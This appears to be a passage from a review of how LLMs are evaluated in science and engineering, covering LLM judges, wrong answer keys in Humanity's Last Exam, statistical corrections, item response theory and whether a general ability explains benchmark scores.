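Explanations are expensive for experts to mark and can't be checked by running them, as code can, so many suites use an LLM judge. *Geo-Expert* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents three language models trained on geology and a test for them called Geo-Eval. GPT-4o marks the answers to the test's 387 open questions from 0 to 10 by comparing them with expert-written reference answers.

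DeepSeek-R1 first extracted 2,591 questions from geology textbooks. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B-geo, the smallest of the team's own models, then answered all of them, and a third model, GLM-4.5, scored both sets without being told which model had written which answers. The team kept questions on which the two scores differed by no more than four points. Geology professors then screened these questions and rewrote some.

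| Model | Geo-Eval score (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.15 |
| Qwen3-32B-geo | 6.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.74 |
| Gemma-3-27B-geo | 6.59 |
| Qwen3-8B-geo | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o | 5.93 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.12 |

GPT-4o graded the answers and was also one of the models being graded. If it favoured its own answers, the effect was too small to put it ahead of Qwen3-8B-geo. On one question it gave its own answer 0 and Qwen3-8B-geo's answer 9.

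That question asks what the local thickening of a wedge causes and how the deformation is accommodated. GPT-4o wrote about cracked concrete and worn gears. In the source textbooks, a wedge is a mass of deformed rock, but the question never mentions rocks. Guo and colleagues describe the answer as a hallucination, but it may equally be the result of separating the question from its chapter, as with some of the questions in EarthSE. The geology model had an advantage because its training examples came from the same five textbooks.

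The selection also helped Qwen3-8B-geo because it removed questions on which DeepSeek-R1 did much better than that model. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and point out that the two larger geology models, which were not used in the selection, also improved.

Guo and colleagues also report that the gains from training are statistically significant, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶. The p-value rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the marks are right. A judge that consistently gave higher marks to textbook phrasing would also produce a tiny p-value. Geologists could settle this directly by marking a sample of the same answers. Guo and colleagues recommend this check as a next step and recognise that including a reference answer in the prompt doesn't replace it.

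### How often do judges agree with experts?

The evidence from technical fields is thin. Experts checked just 48 of GeoR-Bench's automatic marks. *Eigen-Agent* (2025) used the model o3-mini to mark answers to biology and chemistry questions, and set out a plan for two experts to mark 20 of the answers without knowing which model had written each one or how the other expert had marked it. The plan is sound, but the sample is so small that even if o3-mini agreed with the experts on all 20, its true rate of disagreement could be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for the perfect runs in ControlHarbor.

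*VeRA* (2026) tested a judge on 50 competition mathematics problems. The judge saw each problem five times, twice with the answer that a program had computed and three times with an altered one, and had to say each time whether the answer was right. When the team required four correct verdicts out of five to accept an item, it wrongly accepted one item and wrongly rejected three, compared with human judgements. Requiring all five eliminated the wrong acceptances but raised the wrong rejections to 14. A stricter rule therefore isn't necessarily more accurate. These problems also had short numerical answers, which are much easier to mark than an explanation of how a fault formed.

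The most worrying result comes from engineering, where LLM judges missed most of the misstated rules that Gull and colleagues planted in EngTrace responses. A judge with a good reference answer may reliably decide whether two final answers match, but assuming that it can tell sound engineering reasoning from unsound is much less safe.

### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Comparing a response with the key works only if the key is right. The best evidence on how often keys are wrong comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a general exam of 2,500 very difficult questions, because several groups have checked its science questions. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised the exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Its official LLM judge is instructed not to question the key, so a model that answers a question correctly scores zero on it if the key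 is wrong.

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Human experts and FutureHouse's own AI literature-search tools checked the answers and the reasoning given for them. The audit found that 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points) directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. The margin allows for chance but not for mistakes by the checkers.

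One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the keyed answer is oganesson. Chemists have made only about five atoms of it and predict it would be a solid. Publications on Earth's noble gases leave it out. Another question asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after it is punctured in a sterile environment. The keyed answer is one hour, but FutureHouse interprets the US pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately.

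The evidence against the key is weaker in a third case. According to the key, adult snakeflies, a kind of predatory insect, have been seen feeding on nectar. The question writer mentioned several papers reporting this, but FutureHouse could find no record of it. That is a good reason to doubt the key, but it doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers had selected questions. Authors had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, and reviewers didn't have to verify an author's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Models could fail a question because it was very hard or because its author had made a mistake, and five minutes is often too short to tell which. The oganesson question also suggests that some authors were trying to trick the models rather than test expert knowledge.

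Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, compared with 15.4% for the exam as a whole. The 18% rose to 25% when they counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's. The remaining four-point gap from FutureHouse's figure is about the size of FutureHouse's margin of error. The two groups also checked different sets of questions, since Phan and colleagues included health, and they judged answers by different standards. An answer can conflict with a published paper and still satisfy an expert who thinks the paper is wrong.

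Neither rule gives the true error rate. Suppose three experts independently check each question, and each mistakenly objects to 5% of the sound ones. The single-objection rule would wrongly flag 14% of the sound questions, and the majority rule only 0.7%. But if each expert has only a 50% chance of noticing a real error, the majority rule would miss half of the errors, and the single-objection rule one in eight. In a specialised field, the majority rule may also discard an objection from the only reviewer who knows the topic.

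### How a filter for hard questions collects wrong keys

Discarding the questions that a model answers correctly raises the share of wrong keys, even if nobody acts on the incentive that FutureHouse criticised. Suppose authors write 1,000 questions in good faith, and 50 have wrong keys. The organisers discard every question on which a model's answer matches the key. If the model correctly answers 80% of the 950 questions with correct keys, 190 of them remain. The model rarely makes the same mistake as the author, so perhaps 49 of the 50 faulty questions remain too. The share of wrong keys has risen from 5% to 49 out of 239, or about 21%.

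A better model makes this worse. If it answers 90% of the sound questions correctly, only 95 of them survive along with the 49 faulty ones, and the share of wrong keys reaches 34%. In general, if e₀ is the share of wrong keys before filtering, a the model's accuracy on sound questions and m the rate at which it matches wrong keys, the share afterwards is:

e = e₀(1 − m) / [e₀(1 − m) + (1 − e₀)(1 − a)]

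As a approaches 1, almost all the remaining questions are faulty. This would explain why so many of MSEarth's hard questions turned out to be invalid. Benchmark builders can still use models to find difficult questions, but the questions left after filtering need far more checking than the original pool did.

### What wrong keys do to scores and rankings

With a share e of wrong keys, a model's observed score is:

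(1 − e)a + em

If 29% of the answer keys are wrong (e = 0.29), a model that answers every question correctly scores 71%. At the organisers' figure of 18%, it would score 82%. A score above the ceiling for a given error rate is a reason for suspicion, because the model must have matched some of the wrong keys. At e = 0.29, a model that scored 80% must have matched at least 31% of them.

A model could match a wrong answer key because it saw the key in its training data or made the same mistake as the question's author. In the ampoule case, FutureHouse found slides online that could mislead a reader into choosing one hour. An AI research tool would get the point if it trusted the slides and lose it if it read the standard more carefully.

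This can reverse a ranking, as the following example at e = 0.29 shows.

| | Accuracy on sound questions (a) | Rate of matching wrong keys (m) | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 75% | 30% | 0.71 × 0.75 + 0.29 × 0.30 = 62% |
| Second model | 80% | 5% | 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.05 = 58% |

The second model answers more of the sound questions correctly but scores four points lower overall. The ranking reverses when one model's lead in a is smaller than e/(1 − e) times the other's lead in m. Here that threshold is 0.41 × 25, or about 10 percentage points, so the second model would need to lead by more than that on the sound questions to come first.

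### Repairing the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba later checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question and answer, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then made the final decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two separate teams of experts proposed corrections, models suggested others, and the internal experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left 689 as uncertain.

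Fewer than 73% of the exam's questions had wrong keys, because some repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others fixed notation. The models' results imply that about 26% of the text-only exam had a changed problem or answer. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on those questions and 9.95 points on the whole text-only exam, and 9.95 is about 26% of 38.0. Most of the other models' results give nearly the same figure.

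The table shows the accuracy of seven models in per cent. The last column is calculated from the others, using 26% as the share of changed questions.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired | All other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 46 |
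| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 24 |

The repairs raised every score but barely changed the overall ranking. GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the changed questions alone but stayed third on the whole exam, where its gap with Gemini shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

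The formula explains why the order held. The models matched the flawed versions between 8% and 20% of the time, a spread of 12 points. With 26% of the questions affected, a spread of that size can reverse the order of two models only if they differ by about four points or less on the other questions. The hypothetical reversal above needed a spread of 25 points. In practice, HLE's errors distorted the scores more than the ranking. This might not hold for a model that had trained on the leaked key.

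More surprisingly, most models did better on the repaired questions than on the rest. Grok's accuracy was 43% on the repaired questions and 24% on the others. The original filter may be part of the reason, because a wrong key could get an easy question through it, and correcting the key makes the question easy again. But models also suggested some of the corrections, so the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give. Having experts repair a sample of the questions without seeing any model's answer would help separate the two explanations.

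Some of the corrections are debatable. One involves speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model plays both parts. The original key was "less than 1", because the two parts run slightly different calculations on the hardware and get slightly different numbers. The corrected key is exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had measured the rate on a real system might well prefer the original.

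The audit also provides little evidence about errors in engineering answers. Zhai and colleagues limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts could settle what was correct. Among the engineering questions they didn't immediately accept, they labelled roughly 70% of the answers uncertain. In biology and medicine, they judged 38% of such answers to be wrong. Engineering answers often depend on unstated assumptions and conventions, so a low rate of proven errors may mean only that nobody could determine whether the answers were correct.

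Models' stated confidence may help auditors with little time find faulty questions. When Zhai and colleagues corrected faulty problem statements, the models' stated confidence rose by 2 to 11 points. Auditors could sensibly start with questions where several models' confidence is unusually low, although a sound question can also produce low confidence.

### What happened to the checked versions

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse had released a smaller, checked set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. HLE's organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating. Other researchers have begun to use the Alibaba team's version. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on how models should divide their computing effort, tested on the first 100 of the 668 questions accepted without changes. With 100 questions, a score near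 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so the answer key is more accurate but the score is less precise. Checked subsets of specialist benchmarks also tend to be small. *Operon-S1* (2026) cites BixBench-Verified-50, a checked subset for computational biology.

Builders of newer benchmarks have started to audit their own questions. For *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) collected 380 multiple-choice questions from 22 bioengineering research groups, and experts reviewed them before any model was tested on them. After testing the models, the team selected the 20 questions with the lowest accuracy and the 20 with the highest. Experts from other groups checked all 40 without knowing which were which, and found that 21 needed revision or removal.

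The team was right to include the easiest questions, because an audit of only the questions models get wrong can find faults that lower their scores but not faults that raise them. At least one of the 21 faulty questions must have come from the easy group, since the hard group had only 20. The fault rate can't be extrapolated to the whole set, because the team rechecked only the 40 hardest and easiest questions. But expert review before release had missed faults in at least 5.5% of the 380 questions, and the other 340 weren't rechecked. The team excluded the 21 from its results, in which the best model scored 90%. If that model had missed all 21, its score on the full set would have been about 85%.

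Errors in human-written answer keys may also become easier to find as models improve. In TheoPhysEval, a 2026 suite of physics calculations, some answers marked wrong because they didn't match the key turned out to be right.

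## Can scores be compared across suites, and is there a separate domain competence to measure?

A model that scores 60% on a geology suite and 40% on a structural engineering suite may be no better at geology than at structural engineering, even if both answer keys are flawless. The geology questions may be easier. They may have four options each, so that guessing earns 25% on average, while the engineering problems ask for a number that is very hard to guess. The geology team may also have let the model search the web or try several times, or accepted rough answers that a stricter marker would reject.

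Some of these choices have large effects. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, tested o3-mini on science questions at different reasoning-length settings, and the highest setting scored 6.8 percentage points above the lowest. The number of attempts can even change which model leads. Du, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SuperGPQA*, took up to 32 answers per question from two models. When they counted each model's most frequent answer, Doubao-1.5-pro scored about 55% to 57% and Qwen2.5-72B mostly 40% to 45%. When they counted a question as correct if any of the answers was right, Doubao led for up to about 15 attempts, but Qwen had overtaken it by 24 attempts. The second method suits a user who can recognise a right answer among many wrong ones, which is often difficult.

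Published comparisons rarely hold all this constant. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) compiles a large table of public scores and notes that these scores may differ in reasoning effort, prompts, judge model, harness and benchmark version.

### Guessing and margins of error

Chance level is the easiest of these differences to remove. If p is the observed score and c is the chance level, the score corrected for guessing is (p − c)/(1 − c). This rearranges the pump example's formula, which assumes that a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, to give the share it knows. A score of 70% on yes/no questions becomes (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 40%. A score of 46% on questions with ten options becomes (0.46 − 0.10)/0.90, which is also 40%, so the 24-point gap between the two scores came entirely from the format.

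The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among all the options. A model that could always rule out two of four options, but never knew the answer, would score 50%, or 33% after correction. Misleading or faulty items can instead make the corrected score too low. Claude 3.7's 41.2% on EarthSE's true/false questions becomes −18%, but the share of answers a model knows can't be negative. The correction also doesn't account for question difficulty.

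Every score also has a margin of error. If a model answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. Claude 3 Opus scored 58.5% on the 147 ControlBench problems, so the standard error is √(0.585 × 0.415 ÷ 147) = 0.041 and the interval is about ±8 points, from 50% to 67%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many problems.

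The formula does not work with five items. If a model gets three of the five right, it scores 60%, and the formula gives an interval from 17% to 103%. An exact calculation gives 15% to 95%, which is still too wide to tell a weak model from a strong one. If the model gets none right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although the true success rate could be as high as 52%.

### Two models on the same items

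Two models usually succeed and fail on many of the same test items, so treating their scores as independent often makes the margin of error for the difference between them too wide. A paired comparison uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Suppose model A answers 150 of the 200 pump questions correctly and model B answers 140. If each had answered a separate set of 200 questions, the standard error of the five-point difference would be 4.5 points, so the lead could easily be chance. When both answer the same n questions, the standard error is √(r + s − (r − s)²/n)/n, where r is the number of questions that only A got right and s is the number that only B got right.

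| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that mostly agree | 136 | 14 | 4 | 46 | 2.1 points |
| Models that often disagree | 110 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 4.2 points |

If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time, while a split of 40 to 30 would be unremarkable. Both rows have the same totals, so a reader needs the results for each item to tell which case applies.

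### One protocol for 285 disciplines

Testing every field in the same way can remove many of the differences between suites. SuperGPQA does this with 26,529 multiple-choice questions from 285 graduate-level subfields, grouped into 72 fields and 13 disciplines. The questions have 9.67 options on average, so random guessing would score about 10%.

People with a doctorate, or working towards one, chose the source material, mainly textbooks and problem collections. Du and colleagues had first given this job to undergraduates and master's students, but experts kept finding the resulting questions too easy or unreliable. Exercise websites were a particular problem, because several leading models gave the same wrong answers as the websites, with the same faulty reasoning. This suggests that the models had learned those answers in training.

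The students then translated the questions into English, turned them into multiple-choice form and wrote wrong options. A program checked the format, and seven language models answered the questions and flagged suspicious ones, such as those where several models chose the same wrong option. Experts with full web access reviewed the flagged questions and reported spending over 30 minutes on each. Finally, the team removed questions that were too easy for models.

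That last step makes it harder to compare fields. If models know much more geology than law, the filter removes more of the geology questions and brings the two scores closer. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the filter may also raise the share of remaining questions that have wrong answer keys.

The table shows results from early 2025 for seven of the disciplines. The third column gives the share of questions that need calculation or formal reasoning.

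| Discipline | Questions | Calculation (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | o1 (%) | o3-mini, high effort (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 9,838 | 66 | 63.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 40.7 |
| Engineering | 7,892 | 55 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 56.4 | 42.8 |
| Medicine | 2,755 | 3 | 59.9 | 62.3 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Agronomy | 485 | 1 | 54.4 | 50.9 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| History | 674 | 1 | 55.2 | 61.0 | 36.8 | 52.5 |
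| Law | 656 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 63.9 | 45.7 | 53.8 |
| Sociology | 143 | 2 | 67.1 | 64.3 | 46.2 | 54.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 67% in sociology and 54% in agronomy, but this doesn't show that it knew sociology better than agronomy. The agronomy questions could be harder, and the sociology score has a margin of error of about eight points because it is based on only 143 questions.

Comparing two models across disciplines is more informative, because both answer the same questions. o3-mini scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o in science and 16 points lower in history. Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain a reversal of that size, so a single general ability can't fully account for these scores.

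The reversal is weaker evidence that each discipline involves a separate competence. o3-mini's lead is largest in science and engineering, where most questions need calculation, and disappears in medicine and agronomy, where few do. A reasoning model with less factual knowledge would show much the same pattern even without any competence specific to engineering.

An overall average does not show the reversal, and as with DesignQA, the model that ranks first depends on the weighting. When every question counts equally, o3-mini leads GPT-4o by 55.2% to 44.4%, because science and engineering supply two-thirds of the questions. GPT-4o is slightly ahead, at 48.8% to 48.3%, if the disciplines are weighted equally instead.

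Du and colleagues also suspect that models from Chinese companies did well partly because many of the questions came from Chinese textbooks. Testing every model with the same protocol doesn't remove this kind of advantage. Although the suite is very large, it has only 190 questions on control science and 50 on geological engineering, so scores in those fields have margins of error of about 7 and 14 points.

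### Putting different suites on one scale

Scores from separate suites can be put on a shared scale if enough models have been tested on all of them. Suppose twenty models were tested on both the geology and the structural engineering suites from the opening example. They averaged 65% in geology and 45% in structures, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each. The model that scored 60% in geology and 40% in structures is then half a standard deviation below average in both, so it is no better at geology than at structures relative to the group.

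Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, does this more carefully by estimating how each item behaves. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, use the two-parameter version, which gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly:

P = exp(aθ + d) / [1 + exp(aθ + d)]

Here θ is the model's ability in the field, d is the item's easiness, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If two items have d = 0, a model of average ability (θ = 0) has a 50% chance of answering each correctly. If a = 2, a model one unit above average has an 88% chance and a model one unit below has a 12% chance. If a = 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of ability. A three-parameter version adds the chance level, so that even a very weak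 model has a 25% chance on a four-option item.

The method needs models that took both suites, or items that appear in both. Otherwise an analyst could add 1 to the ability θ of every model that took the geology suite and subtract *a* from the easiness *d* of every geology item. The sum *a*θ + *d* would stay the same, and so would every predicted answer. The analyst couldn't tell from the data whether the geology suite had harder items or weaker models.

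Item-level data of this kind are becoming easier to find. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* publishes response matrices, which are tables with a row for each AI system and a column for each item. It contains 92.1 million responses from 781 systems to 8.4 million items across 270 benchmarks. If every system had answered every item, there would be about 6.6 billion responses, so at most 1.4% of the cells are filled.

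Some individual matrices also have large gaps. The matrix for Humanity's Last Exam, by Phan and colleagues, has 19 systems and 1,792 questions, and 61% of its cells are empty. One sample question has a solve rate of 100%, but the page shows an answer from only one system. If models have answered different questions, ranking them by average score may favor those with easier questions. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) identifies this as a general problem with averages over part of a benchmark, and uses item response theory to correct for question difficulty.

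Fitting such a model to AI data is harder than fitting it to exam results. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers and far more items than human exams, and that abilities may form clusters instead of a smooth curve. Xie and colleagues had data on 4,272 models, but 98% were community-made variants, mostly of a few original models, so the data contain much less independent information than data on 4,272 unrelated models would.

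Their estimates for each subject also use results from other subjects. A score based on only 100 questions is imprecise, so the method pulls each model's estimated ability in a subject towards its general ability. This should improve accuracy on average, but it may understate a real weakness in a subject with few questions, and that weakness could be what a specialist most wants to know about.

The research group Epoch AI applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index links 41 benchmarks through models that were tested on several of them, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The index is useful for tracking progress after individual benchmarks saturate, but it gives each model a single number, so it can't show whether a model is unusually good at chemistry.

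A common scale still lacks a natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing between values on such a scale depends on the statistical assumptions behind it. A model that moves from 0 to 2 therefore hasn't become twice as good at geology as one that moves from 0 to 1.

### How much does one general ability explain?

If a geology suite measures a separate competence in geology, models should sometimes rank differently on it than on suites in other fields. The rankings are often very similar. Xie and colleagues compared scores in 56 subjects of MMLU, the general multiple-choice test, and found correlations ranging from 0.49 to 0.99, with a median of 0.92.

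Factor analysis estimates a few hidden abilities, called factors, that would produce such correlations. The basic equation is x = Lf + e, where x is a model's list of scores, f is its level on each factor, and e is the error in each score. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each factor. If one factor has high loadings on all the scores and accounts for most of the variance, a single number predicts most of a model's results.

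Recent analyses find such a factor but differ on how much of the variance it explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained 90% across five benchmarks, though with only 19 models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half.

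The range of models affects these figures. Later models do better than early ones at everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations even if the abilities have little to do with each other. In Krakauer's data for four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The later group has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to establish a trend.

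Model size could have a similar effect, and Ryan Kearns tested this in a thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns took the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The puzzles involve tasks such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking items that people swap.

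In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. The factor was related to the models' parameter counts, and Kearns suspected that it reflected size rather than a real ability.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets model size influence each hidden ability and replaces each score B with a multiple of log[(B − c)/(1 − B)], plus a constant. The logarithm is the log-odds of the score after correction for guessing, where c is the score expected from guessing alone. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. Three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They roughly covered simple counting and parsing, intuition about language and causes, and reasoning over many steps. Kearns concludes that model size had produced the illusion of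 a general factor.

The results support only part of this conclusion. When Kearns changed the scale but left size out of the model, the split was almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the new scale, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The model also lets the three factors correlate, so a general ability could still underlie them.

In a simpler calculation in the thesis, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns removed the effect of model size. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but something else also makes models that are good at one task good at others.

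Kearns also used each model to predict scores on a set of puzzles that hadn't been used to fit it. The structured model had a lower average error than an earlier method (1.16 against 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. None of the puzzles requires specialist training, so the thesis can't show whether knowledge of geology or control engineering forms a separate factor.

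Other data show small signs of separate abilities. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor and an additional link between MMLU and a mathematics test, probably because MMLU includes science and mathematics questions. Campbell and Fiske's requirement of discriminant validity seems to hold weakly for broad types of task, but it is less clear that it holds for individual disciplines.

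### Knowledge and reasoning in science questions

Li and colleagues used experiments to study why a model that improves in one field also improves in others, which correlations can't show. They first built SciReas, which combines questions from ten existing suites, including GPQA, SuperGPQA, SciBench and SciKnowEval, and runs them in one harness. After they removed tasks that needed little reasoning and sampled from the larger suites, 15,567 questions remained.

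Models with similar scores on some suites could differ greatly on others. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were within a point of each other on GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and SuperGPQA. o3 scored more than ten points lower than Gemini on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but higher on LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills. Qwen3-32B did much better on SciBench than its overall results would predict. Li and colleagues suggest that developers may tune models for particular tasks.

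Answer format may also explain part of the pattern. Scores on GPQA and SuperGPQA, which are both multiple choice, correlated closely with each other but much less with scores on suites that include free-form answers.

The second part of the study, KRUX, separates knowing the relevant facts from reasoning with them. A model worked through a question, and DeepSeek-R1 extracted general facts from its reasoning, leaving out details of the question. Li and colleagues then gave another model those facts along with the question. They also trained two small models on worked solutions in mathematics or in science. The table shows percentage accuracy on GPQA.

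| Set-up | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3 | 28.1 |
| With facts from its own reasoning | 34.2 | 29.1 |
| With facts from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 47.2 | 43.6 |
| After training on mathematics | 39.5 | 36.2 |
| After training on science | 41.6 | 39.0 |
| After training on mathematics, with DeepSeek-R1's facts | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| After training on science, with DeepSeek-R1's facts | 52.5 | 53.2 |

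DeepSeek-R1's facts helped the small models more than either kind of training did, which suggests that missing facts, or a failure to recall them, limited the models. But a list of facts may also show which ones matter, and working that out is part of solving the problem. Li and colleagues recognise this difficulty and checked facts from 300 reasoning traces by hand. They found none that gave away part of the final answer, but even a general fact can point to the right method.

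The mathematics training contained no science, yet it improved the science scores. The original and mathematics-trained models scored about the same on quizzes of facts from the trained models' reasoning, with 72% and 73% on one quiz for the Qwen model. But adding those facts to the original Qwen model's prompt raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions from 59% to 64%. The training seems to have made the model better at bringing up relevant facts it had already learned.

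Better reasoning and recall are a plausible source of the general factor. A model that learns to reason step by step and search its memory can score higher in chemistry, geology and engineering together without learning anything new about them. Facts are still specific to a field, so a model can still have gaps that better reasoning doesn't fill.

### Do models trained for one field do better?

In Li and colleagues' experiment, science training had no consistent advantage over mathematics training on science benchmarks, although a clear advantage would be expected if domain competence were mostly separate from general ability. The science-trained models scored two or three points higher on GPQA, which is within the margin of error for 448 questions. Across all of SciReas, the mathematics-trained models scored slightly higher (42.0% against 40.5% for Qwen, and 35.5% against 35.3% for Llama).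 Training on both subjects gave the best overall scores, 42.8% for Qwen and 38.6% for Llama.

These were small models, and "science" is much broader than petroleum geology or controller design. More specialised training produced larger gains on Geo-Eval and MechVQA, but both tests closely resembled the training material, and a general model still scored highest on Geo-Eval. A model trained on a particular field usually beats the model it started from, but a much stronger general model may beat both.

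### Two readings of high correlations

The high correlations could mean that most suites are redundant. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard provide only about 1.7 independent signals. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, scores on five inexpensive benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 4.55 points. If that also held for geoscience, a company could estimate a model's score on a geoscience suite without running it.

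However, half of those predictions were off by more than 4.55 points, and the scores of leading models often differ by less than that. Models can also differ substantially in a domain even when the correlation is high. Suppose scores on a hydrology suite have a standard deviation of 15 points and correlate at 0.92 with general ability. General ability then explains 0.92², or 85%, of the variance. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.15, or about six points. Some of that is measurement error, but the rest could be real strengths and weaknesses in hydrology.

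The other interpretation is that the abilities are separate but developers improve them all at once. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world, where each ability takes separate work and developers do that work because customers want all of them. In the alternative, "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

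Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data, although that component was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding agents. The difference between the deep and contingent worlds matters most for small fields. A better general model should also be better at petroleum geology in a deep world, but it might not be in a contingent one, because few customers ask for that skill and developers have little reason to work on it.

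The evidence so far supports a large general component and a difference between reasoning and factual knowledge, but gives much weaker support for a distinct competence in each discipline. Even within one field, suites may not measure the same thing, which could be one reason SimuVerity and CoDyControlBench gave such different results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

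## Do high scores predict useful work in science and engineering?

To test directly whether high scores predict useful work, researchers would need the same models' benchmark scores and success rates on real tasks. They would also need experts to do those tasks, and markers who didn't know whose work they were marking. Comparing the models' scores with their success rates would show whether the benchmark ranks them in the right order for the work. Comparing their work with the experts' would show whether any of them is good enough. Suppose five models score between 50% and 90% on a rock mechanics benchmark and complete between 2% and 10% of a consultancy's jobs, in the same order. The benchmark ranks the models correctly, but a firm that took the 90% score as a sign of readiness would be wrong, because that model fails to complete 90% of the jobs.

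Discipline-specific benchmark suites rarely come with evidence of this kind, and Bean and colleagues found the same for benchmarks in general. In *EAIRA* (February 2025), Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues reported finding few evaluations that took a model through a whole scientific task, and no analyses of how scientists used models in their ordinary work.

### Four ways to evaluate a research assistant

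Cappello's team, led by Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, proposed a methodology to fill this gap. It divides research into seven tasks: posing a question, doing preliminary checks, searching the literature, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, analysing the data and writing the report. It combines four kinds of evaluation.

| Method | What researchers do | What it can show | Main weakness |
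|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice tests | Mark answers to fixed questions | Breadth of factual knowledge, quickly | Little about planning or adapting |
| Open responses | Mark explanations, solutions or code | Reasoning in more depth | Marking is slow and partly subjective |
| Laboratory-style experiments | Take a model through research tasks in a controlled setting | Where in a project it helps or fails | Few projects, each needing an expert's time |
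| Field-style experiments | Record scientists' own use of a model at scale | What scientists ask for, and common failures | No control over the tasks |

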